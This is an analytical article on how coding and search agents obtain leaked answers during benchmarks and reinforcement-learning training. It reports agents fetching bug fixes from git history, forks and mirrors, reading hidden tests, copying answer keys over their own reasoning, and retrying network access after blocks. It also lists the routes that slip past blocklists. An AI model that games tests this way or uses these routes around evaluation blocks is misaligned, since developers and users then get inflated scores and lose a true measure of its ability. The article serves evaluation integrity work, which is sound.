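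In general, suppose a share *x* of rollouts use the leak and pass with probability *q*, while the rest are honest attempts that pass with probability *p*. The average reward is *xq* + (1 − *x*)*p*. Subtracting this from each pass rate gives an average advantage of (1 − *x*)(*q* − *p*) for lookups and −*x*(*q* − *p*) for honest attempts. If lookups pass more often than honest attempts, the first is positive and the second is negative. The pressure toward lookups ends only when every rollout uses the leak, as almost all did by step 200.

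### Does the same happen with the web?

The rise to 99% concerned version history, which an agent can read offline with one command. Searching the web takes more effort and can fail in more ways, so the figure does not apply directly to web lookups. The credit calculation still applies, because it depends only on whether a lookup improves the chance of passing.

Several training teams have seen agents take answers from the web. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents downloaded a project's source code from GitHub during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one agent that fetched the repaired file of the astronomy library Astropy and another that cloned the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), an audit of unrestricted pilot runs found agents searching public code hosts for the fix. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents took fixes from the version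 history and leftover copies of the code, which required no network access, both in training and in tests.

These accounts show that agents take answers from the web, but they give no rates over time. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to showing a trend. It describes agents finding many new ways to get at the fix in the later stages of reinforcement learning, when they tried to reconnect the local repository to GitHub or fetch its history with download tools. The developers responded with a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git` or `curl`, and tells the agent that the action is prohibited.

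A blocklist is more likely to fail in training than in an evaluation, partly because training involves so many attempts. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 finds a copy that the blocklist misses. An evaluation with 500 runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one such case. Liu and colleagues' main training runs use 128 rollouts per step, or 25,600 over 200 steps, so about 26 rollouts would find the copy. Whenever one of those passes and others in its group fail, training makes the behaviour more likely.

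Training can therefore raise the chance that an agent finds and uses a copy the list has missed. In the earlier example, the tester's blocklist catches each of 20 copies with probability 0.9. If the agent finds and uses any given missed copy with probability 0.01, it gets the answer on about 2% of tasks. If training raised that probability to 0.5, the agent would get the answer on about 64% of tasks with the same list. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such a rise for the web, but they show that a blocklist that looked adequate at the start of training may not be adequate at the end.

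### Correcting a score and correcting a model

A habit learned in one environment can appear in another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could earn reward by exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem, which is a different kind of cheating from looking up answers. After training, the models also exploited the tests more often on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 0.04 to 0.41 after training that combined imitation of written examples with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.03 after the imitation stage and 0.17 after reinforcement learning, so that increase came from reinforcement learning.

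Gui thinks that something similar explains the attempts in the sealed sandbox, and that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The small-model experiments make this credible, as do the leaks that so many teams found in their own environments. It is still an inference, because outsiders can't inspect how most of the leading models were trained. A capable model could also work out on its own that a bug in a well-known project probably has a published fix.

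Liu and colleagues point out that a tester can correct an inflated score by tightening the harness, but a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining. Closing the leak afterwards makes the lookups fail, but the model still tends to try them. The developer has also used computing time on rollouts that gave the model little practice at repairing code.

*MiMo-V2.6* tried to address the tendency before reinforcement learning began, by adding training examples made from cases of cheating in early experiments. It also used adversarial tests to search its environments for leaks, and found many routes that had not been seen in training and that its existing cleanup did not cover.

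## Why does blocking a dataset's host leave its answers within reach?

The answer to a research question is usually short enough to fit in a forum reply, so copies of an answer key can end up in places that look nothing like a dataset.

Many benchmark datasets are on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and data, so a tester who wants to hide an answer key would probably block that site first. Some benchmark makers also gate their datasets, so users must register or request access before downloading the files. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are gated. But anyone with access can upload the files again without the gate. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, attributes the leaks it measured to such copies. Some uploaders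 had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers recognise test material and keep it out of training data.

Answers also appear in papers, agent logs and GitHub issues. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) audited agents on BrowseComp. One agent found a paper that presented its question as a case study, along with the correct answer. Another read the published trajectory of a different agent that had worked on the same question. In another case, the source was a GitHub issue that reported a misspelt name in the answer key and revealed the answer by giving the correct spelling.

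Researchers publish logs and trajectories so that others can check their work. Han and colleagues released their complete logs for this reason, but they warn that shared logs can carry benchmark data beyond its original source. Anyone can also copy questions to a paste site, which stores text at a random address that doesn't contain the benchmark's name.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a blocklist of 27 patterns, which gives an idea of how far HLE material had spread. The harness blocks any address that contains one of these patterns, ignoring capitalization and slashes.

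| Type of site | What the list blocks |
|---|---|
| Dataset host | All of Hugging Face, under two domain names |
| Makers of HLE | The benchmark's own site and Scale AI's |
| Homework and document sharing | All of Course Hero, Studocu and Filo; one document on Scribd |
| Research papers | Two papers on arXiv, each at three addresses; one page on ResearchGate; one file on OpenReview |
| Blogs, forums and news | All of Qiita; two posts on Medium; one post on X; one thread on Hacker News; two news articles |
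| Other | The site of Promptfoo, a testing tool; any address containing `last-exam` or `hle-exam` |

Anthropic's blocklist includes one particular post on X, presumably because Anthropic had found HLE material there, since nobody would think to block a single post in advance. That entry doesn't block later posts that quote the same question.

Anthropic therefore also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answer in a source that discusses HLE. People checked the runs it flagged and counted confirmed cases as wrong answers. An improved detector later found three more cases, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

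### What happened when Hugging Face was off limits

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They chose Perplexity because its search filters gave them the most control over sources. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. The table gives the percentage of contaminated questions, except for GPQA, where it gives the percentage of contaminated attempts because each agent answered that set four times.

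| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

This method misses copies on other sites and copies with unexpected names. It can also overcount, because for HLE it looks for the letters `hle`, which also occur in "athlete". It does not check whether the page contained the answer, though in some logs the page almost certainly did. In one, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to an HLE question, compared it with the answer in an ungated copy of the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

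On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10% higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20% higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, but they did so well on the others that the gap was not statistically significant. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions.

These comparisons could mislead if the contaminated questions happened to be easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that had not appeared in the simple comparison.

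If the 15% is in percentage points, the effect on the overall HLE score is about half a point, because only 3.4% of the questions were contaminated. That is small, but Han and colleagues point out that o3 led o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points.

To find out where the agents' useful information came from, the researchers ran all three benchmarks under five search conditions:

- ordinary search, with no restrictions
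- no search at all
- search with Hugging Face blocked
- search limited to Hugging Face
- search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of this gain. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, probably because the models could answer most of those questions without search.

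Han and colleagues conclude that much of the useful evidence, and therefore potentially much of the contamination, is outside Hugging Face. Doing worse with search turned off doesn't prove that an agent relied on contamination, since the same thing happens to an agent that looks up facts in an encyclopedia.

The date limit provides better evidence, which suggests that other sites leaked answers but doesn't identify them. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower when the agents could see only pages from before each benchmark's release, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. The questions should not require later knowledge, so some of the drop may have come from losing access to copies and discussions of the test. But later pages can also explain old facts more clearly, and the filter relies on page dates that are sometimes missing.

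Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that the companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore applies to Perplexity's search in mid-2025 and is weak evidence about agents in general. A company can also lose this accidental protection by improving its page reader. The agents that Pang and colleagues audited a year later opened dataset records on Hugging Face and read the reference-answer field.

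### How much does a leak add on BrowseComp?

Pang and colleagues audited five openly available agents on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp. They counted a leak only if an agent's search or page request matched a pattern such as `browsecomp` or `huggingface` and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. This avoids counting harmless visits to Hugging Face, but it misses leaks from sources that match none of the patterns.

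When the agents were rerun with defences, the harness refused dataset pages on Hugging Face, repositories on GitHub and addresses containing benchmark names. It applied similar rules to search queries and results, and restricted which local files the agents could read. Figures in the table are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, no defences | Accuracy on the same questions, with defences | Fall in overall score |
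|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 5.1 |

Turning the defences on lowers the overall score by roughly the share of leaked questions multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or 5.1 points. Apodex-mini found leaks on 3.3% of questions but solved nearly as many of those questions with the defences on, so its score barely changed.

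Pang and colleagues built a competing agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6% with the defences on. The correction lowered Agents-A1's score from 63.4% to 58.3%, putting it behind Glasseeker-9B. The researchers have an interest in this result, but they tested their own agent under the same rules.

Anthropic made a similar correction to the BrowseComp scores of Opus 4.6. It initially reported a score of 86.81% for a setup in which a lead agent delegated research to several others. An improved detector then flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic added the leaks to its blacklist and reran these questions. The agents still got eight of the 11 right, so the score fell only to 86.57%.

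If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong instead of rerunning them, the score would have been about 85.9%. It did mark flagged answers wrong for the best single-agent setup, where the detector flagged three more cases and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning a question takes more compute, but it lets the agent show whether it can find the answer without the leak. Marking the question wrong assumes that it can't, which was false for most of the 11.

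The 11 cases are about 0.9% of the questions, well below the rates for most agents in the Glasseek audit. They are not a full count, however, because they include only cases that the original detector missed and the improved one found. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate blocklists for HLE and BrowseComp, and the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still has one for HLE.

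### When the questions were public before the benchmark

Some benchmark makers collect existing questions instead of writing new ones. MedMCQA, for example, consists of questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. Students preparing for these exams share old questions on flashcard sites, in forums and in uploaded documents. The questions in Medbullets, another medical benchmark, first appeared on X, where an exam-preparation company posted them in 2022 and 2023. Blocking Hugging Face doesn't block these pages, and a date limit doesn't exclude them if they are older than the benchmark.

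Strictly speaking, such pages fall outside Han and colleagues' definition of search-time contamination, which requires that the material derive from the test set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also include material that closely overlaps with the test. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address that points to benchmark material, such as a dataset page or a site with exam questions.
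- *Question-context leakage*: the agent retrieves the wording of the question or very specific context, such as the article from which somebody wrote the question, but not the answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, tested the company's open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. They chose it mainly because it reveals its full trajectory. For MedMCQA and MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with medical sections, they kept only the longer half of the questions, since short ones tend to test simple recall. They used a language model to identify explicit leaks, and where people checked for leaks it had missed, it had missed about one in six.

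In the table, "answer retrieved" covers all questions with an explicit leak. Accuracy on these questions combines two groups that Wang and colleagues list separately.

| Test | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% |
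| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% |

On MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the explicit answer to 507 questions, nearly a quarter of the test. For 183 of these, it also found the question's wording or context without the answer at some point.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent reaches over 95% accuracy once it has retrieved the answer, however difficult the test, but their MedXpertQA results contradict this. There, the agent got only 72.7% of the 22 questions in the larger group right, or 73.9% if the one remaining question is included. This may be partly because websites often list the options in a different order from the benchmark, so an agent that copies the letter picks the wrong one, and each MedXpertQA question has ten options. With so few questions, a handful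 of mistakes by the detector could also explain the low accuracy.

The trajectories show how quickly an agent abandons its own reasoning. In one MedQA run, Tongyi Deep Research found the question and its answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It dropped the line of thought it had been following and adopted the answer. On MedMCQA, the agent's current prediction was correct in 19% of cases at the moment it retrieved an explicit answer and in 79% one turn later. (Wang and colleagues count a turn without a prediction as wrong, which lowers both figures.)

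Metadata leakage had no such effect. On MedMCQA it occurred for about three-quarters of the questions, and the agent did slightly worse on these than on the others. This very broad category includes any GitHub address and any address containing a word such as "test" or "question", so a page about a blood test could qualify. Agents may also search longer when a question is hard, which makes them more likely to find such addresses.

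Retrieving only the question's wording didn't reliably help either. On MedMCQA, the agent got just 62% of those questions right. But on four of the five tests with enough data to compare, an agent that had found the wording was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer on each later turn as one that hadn't. A question that circulates on one site probably circulates on others. If a blocklist removes the page with the answer but leaves a page with the question, the agent may keep looking.

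### How much do these leaks inflate scores?

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, observed on the HLE questions. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without signs of leakage (20.8%). With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent retrieved the explicit answer to only three of the 149. If it had missed all three without the leak, its score would have been two points lower.

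The estimate is firmer for MedMCQA, which has far more leaks. The agent got about 85% of the other questions right. If it had done equally well on the 507 leaked ones, its score would have been about 2.5 points lower. But the leaked questions may have been harder than average, or search may have found nothing useful about them except the leaked answer. If the agent had got only 72.5% of them right, which was its score on the whole test without search, the loss would have been about 5.4 points. The 4% is therefore plausible for a heavily copied exam, even though the HLE result is weak evidence for it.

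Commercial agents retrieved leaked answers at different rates. Wang and colleagues gave three of them the same 100 MedQA questions and checked the pages they visited. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100. Step Deep Research did so for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Step's search leans towards Chinese sources, which may explain its lower rate. Valyu seems to search selected sources, such as the medical literature database PubMed, instead of the whole web.

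Despite Gemini's 60% figure, search as a whole, including any copying, raised the agent's score by only two points, from 97% to 99%. A leak has little room to raise a score that is already near the ceiling, so copying could matter far more on a test that the model can't already pass from memory.

Valyu's clean result did not hold on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed. Wang and colleagues found leakage on 78% of the questions according to their main text, or 65 of 100 according to their appendix. A curated search engine does not prevent leakage if it covers the source of the test questions.

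### Is the original article a leak?

The PubMedQA cases may not be contamination. If a doctor asks whether a certain drug shortens hospital stays and the agent finds the trial that measured this, the agent has done its job, and the trial article is the best evidence there is. The article also happened to be the source of a test question, but the researchers did not write it for the test.

One way to distinguish a legitimate source from a copy of the test is to ask whether the page would give the answer if the benchmark had never existed. A company's accounts, a museum catalogue or a clinical trial record would, but a re-uploaded dataset, another agent's trajectory or a paper's list of sample questions would not. This works for tests such as BrowseComp, whose makers wrote new questions about facts that were already on the web, because the agent is supposed to find those facts.

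The rule fails for old exam questions, because the flashcards would exist without the benchmark. For these questions, it makes more sense to judge a page by its contents. Wang and colleagues instructed their detector to report a leak only if a page repeated long stretches of the question word for word and also gave the correct answer. A practice question about a similar patient with different test results did not count, and neither did a clinical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. This standard still lets an agent read the material in a medical textbook.

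How much a reachable answer matters also depends on what the test is for. The makers of HLE wanted questions that "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval", according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, so a page with the answer removes most of the intended difficulty. On a search test, the difficult part is finding the right page. Han and colleagues recommend judging search agents mainly on tests designed for search, partly because older tests were never meant to measure search.

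In some runs, an agent both works out the answer and looks it up. In one of Pang and colleagues' cases, an agent had already worked out the answer from independent sources when it guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found an answer key that matched its answer. The agent clearly looked for the key, but Pang and colleagues note that this does not show that the key produced the correct answer. Marking the run as wrong would deny the agent credit for its research. A rerun with that copy of the key blocked would probably show whether the agent needed it.

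Distinguishing legitimate lookups from leaked answers takes work. *RMA* (2026), a study of agents for research mathematics, allowed web search on problems whose solutions were already online. Agents could look up a known theorem but not a posted solution, so the researchers reviewed every outside address the agents had opened. For another collection of problems, they turned web search off.

A page's address seldom shows whether it contains evidence for an answer or the answer itself, because the same site often hosts both. The preprint server arXiv, for example, has both the paper that contains the evidence and the paper that prints the answer key. A tester can block all of Hugging Face without losing much, since few questions about history or medicine depend on it. Blocking all of arXiv would remove much of the scientific literature, so Anthropic's list blocks only two papers there, and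 any other arXiv paper that quotes the exam remains accessible.

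## Why does blocking a repository leave its bug fix within reach?

Developers copy whole repositories as part of their ordinary work, and every copy made after a bug fix includes it, so the fix spreads without anyone having to repost it the way people repost answer keys.

Git makes these copies exact. According to its documentation, Git stores each file under an identifier, a 40-character checksum computed from the file's contents. A file containing only the line `test content` gets an identifier that begins with `d670460b` on any computer. Git computes a directory's identifier from the names and identifiers of the files in it, and a commit's identifier from those of the project's top-level directory and the previous commit, along with the author's name, the date and the message.

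A commit's identifier depends on every file in the project and on every earlier commit. A copy of the project has the same commits with the same identifiers. A web address specifies only where one copy is, so a rule against `github.com/acme/forms`, the invented project from earlier, does not block the identical commit at `github.com/jdoe/forms`.

Developers also copy fixes without the commit history, for example when they apply a fix to an older version they still support. The resulting commit has a new identifier because it follows a different commit, but the changed lines, which are what the agent needs, can be identical.

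### Forks that share storage

On GitHub, a fork may give access to a bug fix even if it was made before the fix. A project and all its forks form a network, and according to GitHub's *Forks*, the repositories in a network share Git data, so commits pushed to one can be accessible from the others. If somebody forked `forms` in 2015 and never updated the fork, its address may still serve a fix that the developers merged in 2019. An agent would need the commit's identifier to get the fix this way, but bug trackers and release notes often quote it.

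The fix can also remain available in a fork after the original repository is no longer public. If the owner deletes a public repository, GitHub makes an active public fork the new upstream repository. If the owner makes the repository private instead, its public forks stay public.

A tester could ask GitHub for a project's forks and block each one, but a popular project can have thousands, and GitHub's records are incomplete. GitHub records a fork when a user clicks the fork button. *Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) measured how incomplete these records are, using 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories. The researchers also looked for repositories that shared a commit, or that had contained exactly the same set of files at some point in their histories.

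| Sign that two repositories are related | Repositories with at least one relative | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own fork records | 18.5 million | 44.7% |
| A commit in common | 20.1 million | 48.4% |
| An identical set of files at some point | 25.3 million | 61.1% |

GitHub's fork records missed between 1.6 and 6.8 million related repositories, or 4% to 16% of the total. For example, GitHub hosts several complete copies of the Linux kernel's history that it does not record as forks, because kernel developers make their copies with Git itself instead of GitHub's fork button. The higher figure is less certain, since Pietri and colleagues could not rule out that some repositories with identical files are unrelated. The study is also more than six years old and omits copies hosted outside GitHub.

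Mockus (2026), in *Deforking the World of Code*, used a newer and larger collection of 269 million repositories from many code hosts. Grouping them by shared commits gave 14.0 million families of two or more repositories. About 5.5% of the families had members on more than one host, and 1.5% had their main repository outside GitHub.

That 5.5% probably understates the risk for a benchmark. Most families are small, but benchmark makers tend to choose well-known projects with many forks, and each additional copy is another chance that one is on a different host. Mockus also counts a repository as being on GitHub if its name doesn't identify another host. However, the grouping sometimes joins unrelated projects that share a trivial commit, which can make a family look more widespread than it is.

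About 65% of the 135 million forks in GitHub's public event records are missing from the collection. Mockus describes these as empty forks or forks that nobody ever pushed a change to. An untouched fork adds nothing to a study of how developers work, but it matters to a tester because it is a complete copy of the project as of the day it was forked, including the bug fix if the fork was made after it.

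### Copies of single files

Developers also copy files from one project into another. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects that were not forks. Only 85 million of their 482 million files in four programming languages were distinct, so at least 82% of the files were identical to another file in the collection.

One common cause is vendoring, in which developers store a library's code inside their own project so that they don't have to download it separately. Vendored copies can be nested. Mockus found that the Chromium browser's code is inside Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and that Qt is inside Debian, a Linux distribution. A fix to Chromium can therefore also be in two other organisations' repositories.

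These studies show that a tester who lists only the forks GitHub tracks will miss some copies. None of them counted how many copies of a particular fix are online, and the 82% figure, which is nine years old, is not an agent's chance of finding one. A vendored file may date from before the fix, in which case the agent gets only the bug it already has.

### Other services that hold the fix

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that an agent working on a task from the coding benchmark SWE Atlas requested the "verbatim" source of the project's own test file from a plain-file address like the one in the earlier example. The response contained the structure of the tests and their expected values, which then appeared in the agent's work. To close this route, a tester has to block the plain-file, program and download domains as well as the site that people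 visit in a browser.

Some independent services provide copies of files hosted on GitHub. For example, jsDelivr delivers files to web pages from its own servers, and Sourcegraph lets programmers search and read code from many public repositories. When an agent requests a file from such a service, the sandbox never connects to GitHub, so a rule blocking GitHub does not apply. The tester has to know the service exists and block it by name.

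Projects often keep a mirror on another code host such as GitLab. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes research that found some projects being actively developed on GitLab after starting there as mirrors of GitHub repositories. A tester can block a known mirror by its path or block all of GitLab, which also cuts off many unrelated projects.

Software archives keep copies of repositories. The largest is Software Heritage, a non-profit project that preserves public source code. In *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (Software Heritage, 2026), the project's director says the archive holds more than 400 million projects with their complete histories. By March 2026 it held 28 billion source files (Software Heritage, 2026). Software Heritage is also setting up mirrors of the archive in other countries, so blocking its main site may eventually not be enough.

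A keyword rule does not reliably block access to the Software Heritage archive, which computes identifiers for its contents the same way Git does. SWHID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a Git commit identifier can be used directly as the basis for the archive's identifier, which keeps working if the original repository disappears. An address built on that identifier need not contain the name of the project or its owner, so a filter that looks for `acme/forms` can miss it. Blocking the whole archive does little harm, because few programming tasks need it.

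Web archives keep copies of pull requests and other pages. A keyword rule can catch many of these copies, as in the earlier example. Blocking a whole archive can also keep an agent from finding documentation that has since gone offline.

Linux distributions also keep copies of bug fixes. A distribution such as Debian supports old versions of programs for years, and its maintainers often apply a security fix to the old version instead of moving users to a new one. They keep many of these changes as separate patch files. Such a patch can be more useful to an agent than the project's own repository because it may be written for the exact version in the sandbox, while the project's current code may have changed in many other ways since. Each distribution has its own sites for these files, and a tester has to block them all.

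Some developers review changes by email, in messages that quote the full patch. Public archives store these messages, often at addresses made up of a date or a message number. Pastes and blog posts explaining a bug can also show the fix. A tester can block the archives of a project's own mailing list, but cannot list every place where somebody has quoted a few lines of code.

Released packages carry the fix as well, through channels that the agent often needs for its ordinary work.

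### Pages that republish the benchmark

All these copies exist because people use the software, but turning a bug into a benchmark task creates more copies of its fix. A dataset such as SWE-bench stores the reference fix and the hidden tests next to each bug report, so that the harness can check its setup and grade the agent. Any site that republishes the dataset has the answers to hundreds of tasks.

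One agent in Cursor's audit found a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed both the hidden tests and the reference fix, Jain reports. Another agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the error text they checked for directly into its code. Liu and colleagues also list a mirror of the benchmark among the things an agent in training can reach on an open network.

A mirror like this is worse for the tester than a fork because it includes both the fix and the tests that decide whether the agent passes. A fork has only the fix, which the agent may still have to adapt. Blocking the projects' addresses doesn't block the mirror, since the page belongs to none of the projects. To find these copies, the tester has to search for the benchmark's name, its task labels and a few distinctive sentences from its bug reports, and repeat the search as new copies appear.

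### A worked example with twelve locations

Suppose the developers of a fictional project, `forms`, merged a bug fix in 2019. The table lists twelve places where an agent might find the fix today and shows which of three rules would block each one. The path rule blocks addresses that begin with `github.com/acme/forms`. The host rule blocks all of GitHub's domains. The third rule blocks those domains as well as Sourcegraph, jsDelivr and raw.githack, the last two of which serve files from GitHub.

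| Location of the fix | Path rule | Host rule | Host and known mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull request | refused | refused | refused |
| GitHub's version for programs | open | refused | refused |
| Repaired file as plain text | open | refused | refused |
| Fork on GitHub | open | refused | refused |
| Repaired file through jsDelivr | open | open | refused |
| Copy on Sourcegraph | open | open | refused |
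| Mirror on GitLab | open | open | open |
| Software Heritage | open | open | open |
| Web archive's copy of the pull request | open | open | open |
| Distribution's patch file | open | open | open |
| Mailing-list message or paste | open | open | open |
| Copy of the benchmark with solutions | open | open | open |

The path rule blocks one location, the host rule blocks four, and the widest rule blocks six. A path rule as thorough as the one in SearchSWE, which also covers the program version and the plain files, would block three. If the tester added GitLab, Software Heritage and the web archive to the widest rule, it would block nine. The remaining three are hard to list because they can be on almost any site.

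These locations are invented, and each row can stand for one copy or thousands. The work of finding mirrors also grows with the number of projects. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 projects, SWE-Bench Pro on 41, and SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent bugs, on 223. One person could look for mirrors of 12 projects by hand in a few days, but 223 would be a large job, and the results would slowly go out of date.

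Counting locations understates the host rule's effect, because agents don't choose locations at random. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding and using the fix at each of the four GitHub locations and a 1% chance at each of the other eight, with each outcome independent of the others. With no rule, it gets the fix on 78% of tasks. The simple path rule only lowers this to 68%, because the agent can still use the other three GitHub locations. The host rule lowers it to 8%, and the widest rule to 6%.

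The result depends on how hard the agent looks elsewhere. If the chance at each location outside GitHub is 5% instead of 1%, the agent still gets the fix on 34% of tasks under the host rule and on 26% under the widest rule. A block may raise that chance, because an agent that can't open the pull request has a reason to try other places.

### What a wider block breaks

Blocking all of GitHub works much better than blocking one repository, but it also removes the usual source of documentation, bug discussions and example code for most other projects, including the libraries the agent has to work with. Di Cosmo estimates that about three-quarters of the world's public software is on GitHub.

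*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 307 tasks from 43 real projects. In each task, an agent has to replace a library that has a known security flaw with a safe version, without breaking the project. To keep agents from looking up the solution, the researchers blocked GitHub, jsDelivr, raw.githack and Sourcegraph.

Blocking GitHub interfered with the projects' normal operation. Gradle, a tool that builds Java programs, needed files from GitHub, so the researchers had to put them in the sandbox beforehand. Two of the 43 projects download something from GitHub during setup, so the researchers exempted them from the block. The exemption keeps these projects running but also restores the access that the block was meant to prevent. If the two projects have an average number of tasks, about 14 of the 307 tasks ran without this protection.

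The agents also lost access to release notes on GitHub, where developers usually explain which changes in a new version will break older code. All three agents did worse on upgrades to a new major version, which often contain such changes. Claude Code working without outside security advice passed 70% of the smaller upgrades but 42% of the major ones. Major upgrades are harder anyway, and Pasiunaite and colleagues did not run the tasks with GitHub unblocked, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the missing notes.

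The comparison between agents is still fair if they all worked under the same block. The scores are harder to interpret for ordinary use, where programmers can read release notes whenever they like. The researchers work for Snyk, whose own agent came first, but such a block would give it no obvious advantage.

Over-blocking lowers scores and leaks raise them, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that an agent which can't install the software it needs may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In the results, this failure looks the same as a failure to understand the bug. A tester can detect much of the problem before any agent runs by applying the reference fix with the block in place and checking that the project still builds and passes its tests. This check won't reveal whether the block also cuts off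 useful documentation, because applying the reference fix doesn't require any.

The widest rule breaks more than the host rule does. Many web pages load their scripts from jsDelivr, so blocking it may break pages that the agent opens in a browser or a web application that it is trying to repair. The gain in the worked example was only two percentage points for the less persistent agent. Whether the gain justifies the breakage depends mostly on how often the agents being tested use such services, which a tester can check by searching existing trajectories for the services' addresses.

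### How an agent finds another copy

Blocking GitHub cuts off the copy of the fix that agents use most directly. An agent can still find the fix in a distribution's patch or a mailing-list message, but it has to know that such sources exist or come across one in a search.

The bug report makes the fix easier to search for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, describes agents that searched for the exact title of a bug report or the text of an error message. It says such searches can find the fix in several places, including bug trackers, package archives and ordinary web pages. A tester could remove the report's title and number from the task, but the error message usually has to stay because the agent needs it to understand the bug.

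One example in the vulnerability-patching study is a bug in xz, a Go library for compressed files, that let a function read an unlimited amount of input. The agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, made four web requests right after reading the bug description, and the last fetched a commit with the fix. Eleven turns later, it submitted its own version, which passed both the security test and the developers' test. The study concludes that the fix for a historical bug is "at most one web query away", because search engines index public bug reports within hours and the description usually contains a function name or an official vulnerability number.

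In its final message, the agent wrote that its change followed the fix in Go's standard library, and it cited the address it had fetched. Two projects can have the same flaw, and the fix for one then shows how to fix the other. If the commit came from the standard library, blocking xz and all its forks would not have stopped the agent. It is also debatable whether this counts as contamination, because a programmer who encountered the bug in xz could have consulted the standard library's fix too, if it already existed.

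Blocking the host can be enough if few other copies exist. Superconductor, which sells a shared workspace for coding agents, tests agents on ten substantial changes to its own product. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes an audit of 339 runs. In 49 of them (14%), the agent had retrieved the developers' solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 runs and studied it before writing its own version in the other 17. In 12 of the 49 runs, the agent had used GitHub's command-line tool, API or search.

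The company then removed the later history from the sandbox and blocked GitHub's two main domains, their subdomains and the storage service that delivers repository contents. In the new runs, Rajendhran found no reference to the original solution or any later commit, and only two agents tried to fetch more history. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth.

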